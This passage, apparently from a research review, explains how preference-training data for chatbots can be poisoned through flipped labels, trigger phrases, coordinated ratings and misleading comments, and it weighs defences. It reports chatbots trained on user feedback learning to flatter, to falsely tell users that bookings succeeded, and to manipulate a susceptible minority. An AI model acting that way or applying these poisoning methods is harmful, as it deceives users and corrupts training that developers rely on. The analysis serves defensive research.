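The researchers flipped the labels on 5% of 330,000 comparisons and trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA on them. Its answers were longer than an unpoisoned model's on 73% of the test questions, and their average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). When the researchers skipped the second and third steps and flipped random comparisons from the first, the answers were longer on only 57% of questions. Choosing the labels carefully also made the attack less obvious, because the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% after random flips. But the attacker has to see the whole dataset and flip about 16,500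 chosen labels, which is more realistic for a dishonest dataset publisher than for a single annotator.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, inserted new comparisons into two datasets to make a chatbot praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. A language model rewrote good replies to mention the subject, and the researchers labelled the rewritten replies as better than ordinary replies or than replies with the opposite attitude. One dataset derives its labels from Reddit users' votes on replies to questions, but the researchers added their comparisons without voting on Reddit. The inserted comparisons made up 1% of the Reddit dataset and 4.6% of the other.

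The researchers then had an 11-billion-parameter chatbot write 32 answers to each prompt, used the poisoned reward model to pick the best one, and trained the chatbot on that answer. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, subject and attitude, meaning that the wanted mentions had kept increasing and appeared in at least 10% of the answers. In ten of the twelve attempts to produce praise, they appeared in at least 95%.

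The reward model picks one answer from 32, which helps to explain this growth. If 5% of a chatbot's answers mention Coca-Cola, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 32 will, and a reward model that favours such answers will usually pick one. In the experiments, the attack always succeeded when the chatbot mentioned the subject in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. However, people would soon notice a chatbot that mentioned Coca-Cola in nearly every answer.

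The poisoned replies closely resembled the honest ones, so Baumgärtner and colleagues consider them hard to screen out. But a reward model trained on honest comparisons rarely picked the poisoned chatbot's answers that mentioned the subject until most of the chatbot's answers did. The researchers therefore recommend that developers get the reward model's comparisons from a different source than the replies the chatbot learns to imitate.

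### Results that vary with the model and the subject

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried the same attacks on 21 language models. In one attack, they took 3% of a set of comparisons, added "What do you think?" to the prompt, and rewrote the better answer to mention a chosen subject. They then trained each model with DPO. The table shows, for five of the models, how much the percentage of answers mentioning the subject rose when a prompt ended with that question.

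| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 47.0 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 |

An experiment with one model and one subject is a poor guide to what poisoning rate would be dangerous elsewhere. The larger Llama 2 resisted poisoning much better than the smaller one, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was the most vulnerable of the five. In a later version of the study with 22 models, Fu and colleagues again found that larger models were not reliably safer. They also found that phrases absent from the poisoned data could trigger the behaviour, so blocking the original phrase might not stop the attack.

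A model can also learn a false preference without fully acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favoured answers with hostile remarks about AI when the prompt was about AI. After DPO, the models had learned this preference, but the answers they wrote only partly reflected it. DPO makes one answer more probable relative to another, but both may remain much less probable than a third.

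### How many false labels an attacker needs

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many comparisons an attacker must supply to make training produce a particular model. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper's results show that the number of inserted comparisons must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. A poisoning rate of 5% means 2,000 false labels in a dataset of 40,000 and 50,000 in a dataset of a million.

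Yang and colleagues' theory gives a minimum number of flips for the simple models described earlier. Even if training reached the model the attacker wants, the honest comparisons would pull it towards the model they would have produced alone. The flips must cancel this pull, and each can cancel at most 2β of it, so with β at 1 and a pull of 500, the attacker needs at least 250 flips. Doubling the dataset with similar comparisons would roughly double the pull and therefore the minimum number of flips.

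The attacker also needs flips that push in the same direction. Ten such flips, each of strength 1, can cancel a pull of 10, but the attacker needs 100 if each pushes at right angles to all the others. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that, for some datasets and targets, no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

Finding the smallest set of label flips that produces a target effect is computationally hard in general, so the researchers propose a shortcut. It flips the label whose effect best matches the target, subtracts that effect from the target, and repeats with what remains. In a test on 50 Reddit comparisons, it found all seven flips the researchers had used to define the target, in about a seventh of a millisecond. This was an easy case, because they knew a solution existed and the poisoning rate was 14%.

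The theory and the experiments are consistent because the attackers have different goals. Nika and colleagues' attacker has to control the whole model, whereas Rando and Tramèr's only has to add one new behavior, which honest comparisons do not address. But Rando and Tramèr used only one dataset, so their results do not show whether 212 labels would still corrupt a reward model trained on ten times as much data.

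### Poisoning two stages of training

Developers usually train a chatbot to imitate example answers before they train it on preferences. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned both stages. The example answers included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. The researchers replaced some of these refusals with harmful answers and added "I need an honest answer, no games" to the corresponding requests. For the second stage, they added the same phrase to some of the requests in Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and flipped the preference labels for those comparisons. The table shows how often a small Qwen model, trained with DPO in the second stage, gave harmful answers to requests that contained the phrase.

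| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned comparisons | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Preference training on honest labels seemed to remove the effect of the poisoned refusals, but a small share of false comparisons brought it back. The attack in the fourth row needed fewer false items than the one in the second, about 450 against about 640, because 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples. Sanderson and colleagues treat the two attacks as equal in size, at 1.5% each.

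With PPO, neither poisoned refusals nor poisoning 5% of the comparisons had much effect alone, but together they succeeded on the larger models. This is probably because a poisoned reward model can reward harmful answers only if the chatbot sometimes writes them, and the poisoned refusals train it to do so. However, Rando and Tramèr report that their 5% attack worked even when the example answers were not poisoned. The two teams used different models, trigger phrases and measures of success, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

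DPO is easier to attack because it trains directly on the answers in the dataset. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) had already found DPO more vulnerable than PPO, according to Sanderson and colleagues' summary.

### Removing the most influential comparisons

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai used their earlier calculation as a defence. The developer chooses a number *K*, the most flips the defence has to withstand, and calculates how much flipping each comparison would change training. The result depends on how different the two responses are and is the same whichever one is labelled "better", so an attacker cannot hide a comparison's influence by flipping its label. The developer then removes the *K* comparisons with the most influence. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

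The method does not distinguish false labels from honest ones, so it also discards useful data. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and *K* is 50. The 50 most influential comparisons have an influence of 1.5 each, and the rest 0.4. Without the defence, 50 flips can shift the average push on the model by at most 50 × 1.5 / 1,000, or 0.075. After trimming, they can shift it by at most 50 × 0.4 / 950, or 0.021. But removing the 50 comparisons can itself shift the average by up to 0.095, according to the paper's formula.

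With trimming, the two limits add up to 0.116, which is worse than the limit of 0.075 without it. The trimmed total is worse for any dataset, because its general formula includes all of the untrimmed limit plus other terms. The guarantee therefore does not prove that trimming is safer than ordinary DPO. The benefit of trimming depends on whether the model would have learned much from the removed comparisons that it doesn't learn from the others.

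Yang and colleagues tested the method by flipping 48,000 of 160,000 Reddit comparisons (30%). They measured how far the model's choices were from those of a model trained on honest labels. When the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, trimming reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. When the attacker chose flips with the shortcut described above, trimming reduced the distance by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118. In that second test, both the defended and the undefended model had an extra penalty for moving away from the starting point.

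The developer in these tests knew exactly how many labels were false. The guarantee no longer holds if *K* is too low, and the method wastes honest data if *K* is too high. In further tests with lower poisoning rates, the loss of honest data and the extra penalty sometimes did more harm than the attack. The main results also cover only the simple kind of model, not a full language model.

### Raters who exaggerate

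Some raters only want a chatbot that suits them better, and exaggerate to get it. Suppose five people want answers of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 sentences, and the chatbot uses the average, 4. The last person can get 8 sentences by asking for 28. If the chatbot used the median, it would write 3 sentences in both cases, and the last person would gain nothing by exaggerating. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want.

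Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing ways of training on human feedback are not strategyproof. A single strategic rater among *k* can make the model substantially misaligned. They also prove that any strategyproof method must perform *k* times worse than the best possible model.

The loss occurs because such a method cannot rely on people's claims about how much they care. Suppose 51 people would each gain one point from short answers, while 49 would each gain ten from long answers. Long answers would produce 490 points in total and short ones 51. A majority vote would choose short answers, but a method that added up the claimed points would give everyone a reason to claim ten.

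Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a cautious method based on the median. It is approximately strategyproof, and it approaches the best possible model as raters and comparisons increase, if the comparisons cover enough of the possible answers. Like other median-based methods, it gives no protection once Sybil accounts outnumber honest raters.

### Checking raters against a trusted signal

Truth discovery, which infers raters' reliability from their agreement with each other, also tends to fail when most raters are biased in the same way. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, propose judging raters by a trusted but noisy signal, such as a safety rule that the developer can check. They call it "objective decoupling" when training settles on what raters reward instead of what is good.

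All raters start with equal weight. At random moments, the system compares their scores with the signal and multiplies each rater's weight by

e^(−η × |rater's score − signal|)

where η controls how fast the weights change. The system then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and trains on the weighted average of the scores.

Ghasemi and Crowley prove that a rater who keeps full weight can be wrong by at most twice the signal's noise. Let *R* be the true value of an answer, *z* the signal and *y* a rater's score. The signal's noise, σ, is the average of |z − R|. (This σ is a number, not the function in the loss formulas.)

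1. An honest rater reports *R*, so the average distance between that rater's scores and the signal is σ.
2. Let *b* be the average error of a dishonest rater, |y − R|. The distance from *y* to *R* cannot be more than the distance from *y* to *z* plus the distance from *z* to *R*. The dishonest rater's average distance from the signal is therefore at least b − σ.
3. To keep as much weight as an honest rater, the dishonest one must be no further from the signal on average. This requires b − σ ≤ σ, so b ≤ 2σ.

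Suppose the signal is off by one point on average and a dishonest rater is off by five. The dishonest rater then differs from the signal by at least four points on average, while an honest rater differs from it by one. With η at 0.5, each check divides the dishonest rater's weight relative to an honest rater's by about 4.5. After five checks, the dishonest rater has less than a thousandth of the honest rater's weight, so even a large dishonest majority would have little influence.

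Only a rater who can anticipate the signal's errors could reach the limit of 2σ. If those errors average zero and the rater's own errors are unrelated to them, the limit is σ.

The proof assumes that the signal is not systematically biased and that honest raters make no mistakes. If honest raters are wrong by τ on average, the same argument gives a limit of 2σ + τ. The method also needs some honest raters, because otherwise no rater deserves the weight that dishonest raters lose.

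The signal must also cover subjects that people lie about. In one of Ghasemi and Crowley's tests, a program had to cross a grid to a goal, avoid lava and ignore worthless "candy". Eight out of ten simulated raters praised the candy and played down the lava. The signal covered only the lava, but that exposed them, and the program learned the right route. Raters who told the truth about lava and lied only about candy would presumably have kept their weight.

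In another test, a standard truth discovery method worked best when 20% of raters were biased, but failed once they became the majority. The new method still worked when 80% were biased. These experiments used only simulated raters and did not train a language model. An attacker could also use Sybil accounts, replacing discredited accounts with new ones that start at full weight. The influence limiter for recommender systems gives new accounts almost no influence.

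The same reasoning applies to preference labels. If a trusted check chooses the wrong answer in 10% of comparisons, a rater could give false labels in up to 20% without having their labels weighted less. To do so, the rater would have to agree with all of the check's mistakes and lie in the same number of other comparisons. Many of the attacks above needed a poisoning rate of 5% or less, so a fairly noisy check might not stop them.

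### Answers that a computer can check

Developers don't need preference labels for some tasks, because a program can check the answer to a maths problem against the known solution or run tests on code. In one training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each problem, a rule scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so training favours the two correct answers. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this process uses no preference labels from outside, so an attacker cannot flip them.

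The rule that scores answers protects GRPO training from false preference labels, but those labels would matter again if GRPO used scores from a reward model. The rule also relies on problems supplied with solutions or tests, and an attacker who can change these can make it reward wrong answers. Sanderson and colleagues mention another exception, in which untrusted computers on a network write the answers used in shared training and can poison it through them.

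Many tasks have no such rule. As Rando and Tramèr note, researchers first proposed training on human feedback for goals that are difficult to define. A program can count the words in a summary, but it can't reliably check whether the summary keeps what matters to its reader. There is also no answer key for how to comfort a grieving person, or for when a chatbot should refuse a doubtful request. For these tasks, developers still need people's judgements, or a model trained on them.

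## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in deployed chatbots, from 2025

Paid annotators and published datasets supplied most of the preference labels in the experiments above. Chatbot companies also train on their users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the best-known failure of this training happened without an attacker.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

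OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included newer training data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

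Adding a new reward signal can weaken the influence of an existing one without altering it, and the new signal's weight can determine which answer training favours. OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights it used, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If training adds half of the thumbs score to the main score, the frank answer wins by 1.05 to 1.00. If it adds the whole thumbs score, the flattering answer wins by 1.4 to 1.3.

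Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. A trial with a small number of users also looked good. However, OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one probably favoured the same flattery that the new reward had encouraged. Some expert testers inside the company said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

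The usual defences against manipulation would have done little here, because there were no Sybil accounts to remove and many honest people shared the bias, which a cap on each user's influence would barely have reduced. For the same reason, the incident doesn't show how many false ratings an attacker would need. The result came from the ratings of a huge number of users combined with several other changes, and OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

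OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier in the same week, admits to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company also said it would test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model with a bad personality even if user trials went well. A fixed test works like trusted reference data because users' ratings cannot change its result. But it only covers faults that somebody has thought to test for, and sycophancy was not one of them until it had already become a problem.

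### Rewards from a small minority

GPT-4o became more agreeable in general, but a model can also learn to behave badly only towards the people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. They collected conversations, trained the model to imitate the best-rated ones and avoid the worst-rated, and repeated the process with the updated model.

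In one of the four settings, the chatbot tries to book a flight or a table, and the booking tool returns an error message that the user cannot see. The simulated users tended to give poor ratings to a chatbot that admitted the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drugs or theft and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. The chatbot had already been through safety training and rarely encouraged them at first, but it learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

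Most real people would presumably not reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. Each conversation began with notes like those a chatbot's memory might hold, which gave clues to the user's character. The model learned to encourage the susceptible 2% and gave everyone else ordinary advice. When a man confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife, the model offered to help him understand his anger if the notes described him as independent, but told him that the staff and the family were to blame if the notes described him as gullible.

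A chatbot that encouraged everyone would please two users in a hundred and annoy the other 98. It could please all hundred by encouraging only those two, so the reward is highest when the model can tell the groups apart, and a group's small size does not protect it. In follow-up experiments in which half of the users were susceptible, the model also used subtler clues, such as small differences in the first message, though it was sometimes worse at distinguishing the two groups.

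Williams and colleagues then looked for ways to detect or prevent this. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding examples of safe behaviour did not help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It also improved the test scores, which would make the problem harder to notice.

The researchers also tried screening the conversations, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but not always in a useful way. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings and began to talk users out of booking at all. For example, it told one user who wanted a film festival pass that reading so many subtitles could be tiring. GPT-4o-mini was less able to recognise this behaviour as harmful, so such conversations stayed in the training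 data.

No real people took part, and the researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward bad advice. The notes also described users' characters more plainly than a real chatbot's memory might. The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot can learn through training to identify a susceptible minority, but they cannot show how large that minority is among real users. The researchers list malicious raters as one possible source of such feedback. They did not test this, but in principle a group of accounts that all claimed to be diabetic, for example, could change the answers diabetics receive without affecting anyone else's, and overall ratings would barely change.

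### Teaching a false claim with ratings alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who is an ordinary user. The attacker can write prompts and rate the answers, but cannot write the answers or see any training data.

A chatbot that has no information about an animal called a "wag" will not describe one, so a user who wants to reward a false answer first has to get the chatbot to produce it. The user can do this by asking it to choose at random between two statements, one saying that the wag is a real animal and the other saying that it is not. The user then gives a thumbs-up to the false statement and a thumbs-down to the true one. If the company trains on these ratings, the model may become more likely to say that wags exist when other people ask.

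A thumb applies to a single answer, whereas direct preference optimisation needs pairs. The researchers therefore mainly used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single ratings. For each rated answer *y*, it adjusts the model to reduce

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − z])

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. As in the formula for direct preference optimisation, π and π₀ are the answer's probabilities now and before this training, and β is a setting, here 0.1. *z* is the average of the same logarithm over all the answers the model might now give to the prompt, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall. Before training, the logarithm and *z* are both zero, so the loss is 0.5 for every answer. The loss falls when a liked answer becomes more probable or a disliked one less probable.

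The attack works best when the two statements are about equally likely. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the false one. A thumbs-up on the false statement pushes the model's choice towards it with a strength proportional to 1 − p, because the choice has little room to move if the model was already almost certain to make it. By the same reasoning, a thumbs-down on the true statement pushes in the same direction with a strength proportional to *p*. The false statement appears with probability *p* and the true one with probability 1 − p, so the average push per attempt is

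p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is largest, at 0.5, when *p* is 0.5. If *p* is 0.01 or 0.99, it is only 0.02, so the attacker would need about 25 times as many attempts to get the same initial push. Hillel and colleagues also say that the false answer should be neither rare nor certain, but they attribute the strong signal partly to the logarithm in the loss being near zero. At the start of training, the logarithm is zero for every answer to every prompt, so it cannot explain why these prompts give a stronger signal than others.

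Chatbots often comply with such requests. GPT-5 included the false statement in 43% of its answers, a small Qwen model in 47%, and Zephyr, the 7-billion-parameter model used in the main experiments, in 68%.

### From 5% to 65%

The researchers built a training set of 2,000 rated answers to imitate a company's records, rather than attacking a live service. The attacker's ratings made up 10% of the set. The rest came from a public collection of rated answers on other subjects and stood in for honest users' ratings. After training Zephyr on this data, the researchers asked it to choose between a false statement and a true one about the invented animal.

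| Source of the 200 false examples | How often the model chose the false statement |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% |
| Ratings of random choices | 51% |
| The same, with an ordinary question about the animal added to each prompt | 65% |
| False answers that the researchers wrote themselves | 97% |

Adding the ordinary question probably helped because it tied the false statement to the words that other users would type. The model scored about the same on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning before and after the attack, so a company relying on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

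A model that picked at random would choose the false statement half the time, so the 51% in the second row means the model had lost its preference for the true statement without gaining one for the false statement. The 65% is a mild preference for the false statement. That is still a large change for 200 ratings, which one person could supply in under three and a half hours at one a minute.

### Why honest ratings did not dilute the attack

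Hillel and colleagues repeated the attack with false financial news, such as a sudden fall in share prices, and varied the amount of honest feedback. Before any attack, Zephyr chose the false headlines 34% of the time. With 100 false examples among 10,000 honest ones (about 1%), it chose the false headlines 73% of the time. They conclude that the number of false ratings matters much more than their share of the total.

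They attribute this to the false ratings all pushing in one direction, while honest ratings on other subjects push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them. This fits the earlier experiment with the secret word "SUDO", which no honest annotator had used. The explanation would not apply to a claim that many honest users also ask about and rate.

The training setup probably contributed too. The multiple-choice experiments trained on the data once, in batches of 33 examples, which meant about 61 updates to the model with 2,000 examples and about 306 with 10,100. Adding honest data made the false ratings rarer in each batch but also added batches, so each false rating had roughly the same total effect. A company that kept the number of updates fixed by using larger batches for larger datasets would reduce the effect of each rating. The largest test also had only 10,000 honest examples,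 far fewer than a popular chatbot could collect, so the result may not hold at that scale.

### Much weaker effects in free answers

People usually ask chatbots open questions rather than giving them two answers to choose from. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the invented animal or the false news, the attack had no visible effect with training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were false. With 10,000 examples, half of them false, 16% of the answers repeated the false claims. Their conference poster gives lower figures for large training sets, 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the false news. An attacker who needs thousands of ratings, making up half of all the feedback, is much less of a threat than one who needs 200.

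The multiple-choice test resembles the attack because in both, the model is given two statements and selects one. The ratings may mostly have taught it which statement to select when given both. When the researchers wrote the false answers themselves, 200 examples were enough to make the model repeat the claim in 93% of its free-form answers. A user who can only rate answers is therefore at a disadvantage compared with someone who can write them, and the multiple-choice results partly hide this.

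Insecure code was an exception. The researchers rewarded programs that don't check whether a website is genuine, which could let a criminal intercept the data. With just 200 false examples, 60% of the programs the model wrote for open-ended requests had this flaw. The model could already write code both ways, so the ratings only had to change which version it tended to produce. False ratings may therefore be more dangerous when they reinforce a bad habit the model already has than when they introduce a new one.

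The attack was also weaker with direct preference optimisation, at about 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in free answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those with KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%. According to the abstract of *LLM Hypnosis*, a single user can make persistent, system-wide changes to a model's behaviour. The experiments support this for small models trained on a few thousand ratings that nobody checked.

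Even simple screening might have caught the attack. Two hundred conversations about the same unknown animal, all asking for a random choice, would stand out in a collection of 2,000. A company could also ignore ratings of answers that mostly repeat the user's own words, but it would lose honest ratings on tasks such as proofreading. The attacker could respond by varying the wording, which worked at least as well in the experiments. A cap of ten ratings per account would force the attacker to open 20 accounts, but at the average American price given earlier, the phone verifications would cost only $5.20. Insecure code would be harder to screen out, because many honest users ask for programs and give a thumbs-up to any that run.

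### Four biases in Meta's user signals

Meta found that even honest ratings were too unreliable to use directly as a reward. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five user reactions to a reply from one of Meta's AI characters: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down, giving a "love" reaction, and writing a comment. In a small study, the predictors for continuing and for thumbs-up mostly agreed with the reward model that Meta had trained on annotators' judgements, so the signals carried useful information, but they also had four biases.

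- **Delay.** Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions, even when a question would have been more helpful.
- **Endings.** Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night. The predictor came to favour flattery, and Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
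- **Type of conversation.** The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and making pictures. The predictor could score well by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply.
- **Earlier messages.** The predictor paid too much attention to whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest reply.

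Reinforcement learning would exploit these biases, so Meta uses the two predictors only as extra scores when it ranks candidate replies. This limits the damage because ranking can only choose among replies the model has already written. With eight candidates, it can make a given kind of reply at most eight times as common. The effect can still build up over successive versions, as it did in the experiment that made a chatbot mention Coca-Cola.

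After its twelfth version failed, Meta also began to treat unusually good results as a warning. It aims for its reward model to score a new version's replies above the old version's about 60% of the time, and no more than 65%. An operator can apply this check without knowing whether careless users, biased users or attackers caused the problem.

Meta adopted these rules because of biased feedback and overfitting, but they should also make manipulation harder, since they give annotators' judgements more weight than users' ratings. Meta also removes near-duplicate prompts, which would probably discard many of the repetitive conversations in the *LLM Hypnosis* attack.

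Annotators are a better reference than users, but one annotator's opinion per reply is not enough. Meta had three annotators compare the same pairs of replies and trained reward models on their answers. The main type of reward model matched the choice of one randomly chosen annotator per pair about 59% of the time before this training and 59% to 60% afterwards. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. A company that checks users' thumbs against trusted reviewers would therefore do well to have several reviewers judge each reply.

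Screening the ratings also doesn't stop users from influencing a model through the text of their conversations. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from replies before its reward model scored them, so that emojis could not earn any reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversations, which users help to write.

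### What companies disclose about ratings

Companies explain fairly clearly what happens to a user's data after a rating. When a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the conversation after a rating, along with any custom writing style or preferences the user has set. One click can therefore put many pages of a user's own text into a training set, which is useful to an attacker and may surprise other users.

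Business customers have less influence on training by default. According to a policy page that OpenAI updated in March 2026, the company does not train on their data unless they choose to share it. For developers who build on its models, the account owner has to switch on feedback sharing. Members of the organisation can then click a thumbs-down button in OpenAI's testing page and choose to send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, along with any uploaded files. Requiring the owner's permission limits who can send feedback, so personal accounts, which anybody can open, are easier to use for manipulation.

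The companies disclose much less about how they check ratings for manipulation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes filtering hate speech, adult content and spam from web pages before training, reducing personal information and removing duplicates, but it mentions no check for dishonest ratings. OpenAI's long account of the GPT-4o update doesn't mention one either, though the company had less reason to discuss it there, since nobody had attacked the system.

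OpenAI may well have such checks and keep them secret, because attackers could learn from a published rule how many ratings they could give before anyone noticed. Until a chatbot company publishes something like Bursztein's account of the attacks on Gmail, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 coordinated ratings would reach a commercial chatbot's training data, or whether anyone has tried such an attack.

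## Agents that learn from users' written comments, from 2025

A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked an answer, but not why. A written comment can give the reason, but employees used to have to read it and decide what to change. Language models can now do that work, so one sentence from a user can change a system without anyone at the company reading it.

### Four ways to learn from a sentence

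Suppose a user tells a shopping assistant to give all prices in euros. A system can learn from this comment in at least four ways.

- **Scoring guide.** A language model turns the comment into a criterion, such as "all prices are in euros", and scores further answers against it. Training then favours the answers with high scores.
- **Stored memory.** A language model writes down a lesson, and the system adds it to the assistant's instructions in later conversations.
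- **Revised prompt.** A program called a prompt optimiser rewrites the standing instructions at the start of every conversation.
- **Training target.** The developer trains the model to give the kind of answer that the comment asked for. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that training on criticism from conversations made shopping agents much better at dealing with users' concerns.

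An operator can read an agent's stored memories and revised prompts and delete a bad lesson, whereas training leaves no separate record to delete. But a readable lesson may not show where it came from. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies an attacker who changes an agent's stored skills without editing them, by controlling only the reference answers used to score the agent's work.

### One comment in Self-Rewarded Exploration

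*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Rewarded Exploration, a method for small assistants that work on a user's files. Users usually check a piece of work once and move on, so the assistant gets feedback on only one attempt at each task. The method uses that feedback to judge further attempts that the user never sees.

In one example, the task was to check whether a paper had fairly compared its quantum-computing software with four rivals.

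1. The assistant delivered a report, and the user returned a score of 0.30 out of 1 and a comment. The comment listed omissions, including the fact that the software switches to a different method of calculation for larger problems.
2. A frozen copy of the original model read the task, the report, the score and the comment, and wrote a scoring guide. One criterion covered the switch.
3. The assistant did the task seven more times from a saved copy of the files, without seeing the comment.
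4. The frozen copy scored each attempt three times against the guide, also without seeing the comment, and the median counted. The best attempt got 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75, so its score was 0.75.
5. Training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more probable, as in the GRPO method described earlier. The user's own score was not part of that average.

The user would have given the best attempt a score of 0.90. In another example, a guide written without feedback tended to rank better attempts lower. Across the seven attempts, its ranking had a correlation of −0.50 with the true scores. The user's comment raised the correlation to 0.92.

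After 1,800 research tasks, the assistant's average score on new tasks had risen from 21.3 to 41.2 out of 100. A method that learned only from the first attempts and their scores reached 37.0. A larger language model with the correct scoring criteria simulated the users, so the comments were probably more accurate than most people's would be.

### When most of the comments are misleading

Tan and colleagues also trained the assistant on 320 tasks with unreliable feedback. Each comment had a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 of being deliberately misleading, but the score that came with it was always true. In a separate test, the assistant received scores without comments. The table shows average scores on new tasks.

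| Feedback during training | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 21.30 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration without feedback | 28.23 |
| True scores, 80% misleading comments | 28.95 |
| True scores, no comments | 29.10 |
| True scores and honest comments, after 300 tasks | 32.56 |

Performance declined gradually as misleading comments became more common. Even when 80% of comments were misleading, the assistant did no worse than it did without feedback, but almost all the benefit of the feedback had disappeared. The remaining gain of 0.7 points may be due to chance, since two full training runs with honest feedback differed by nearly as much. In a separate check on 100 tasks, guides based on wrong comments ranked the attempts about as well as guides written without feedback (average correlations of 0.67 and 0.68, respectively), while guides based on honest comments averaged 0.82.

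Tan and colleagues say this resilience is partly because the frozen model reads the task and its source files as well as the comment. One misleading comment asked for a written report instead of a spreadsheet and gave a false percentage, but neither affected the guide. Another comment said to rank the lowest average first, although the task said the highest, and the reversed order became one of the guide's criteria.

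A single false criterion can mislead training. Suppose five of the seven attempts rank the results correctly, two rank them backwards, and all seven are otherwise perfect. If one of the guide's four criteria is reversed, the correct attempts score 0.75 and the backward ones score 1. The average is 0.82, so training favours the backward attempts. The method also divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of the scores, so training would favour the backward attempts just as strongly if the false criterion were one of twelve.

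The test does not show how the method would perform under coordinated manipulation. The simulated user could choose any error for each task, so one comment might demand the wrong format and the next a wrong number, pushing training in unrelated directions. A group could make the same false demand in all 256 or so misleading comments, which would push training in one direction, and could also falsify the scores.

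### Why text is riskier than a number

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* could only rate false statements that the chatbot had already produced. An attacker who can write comments can state the falsehood directly or specify a change, such as reversing one ranking and leaving everything else alone.

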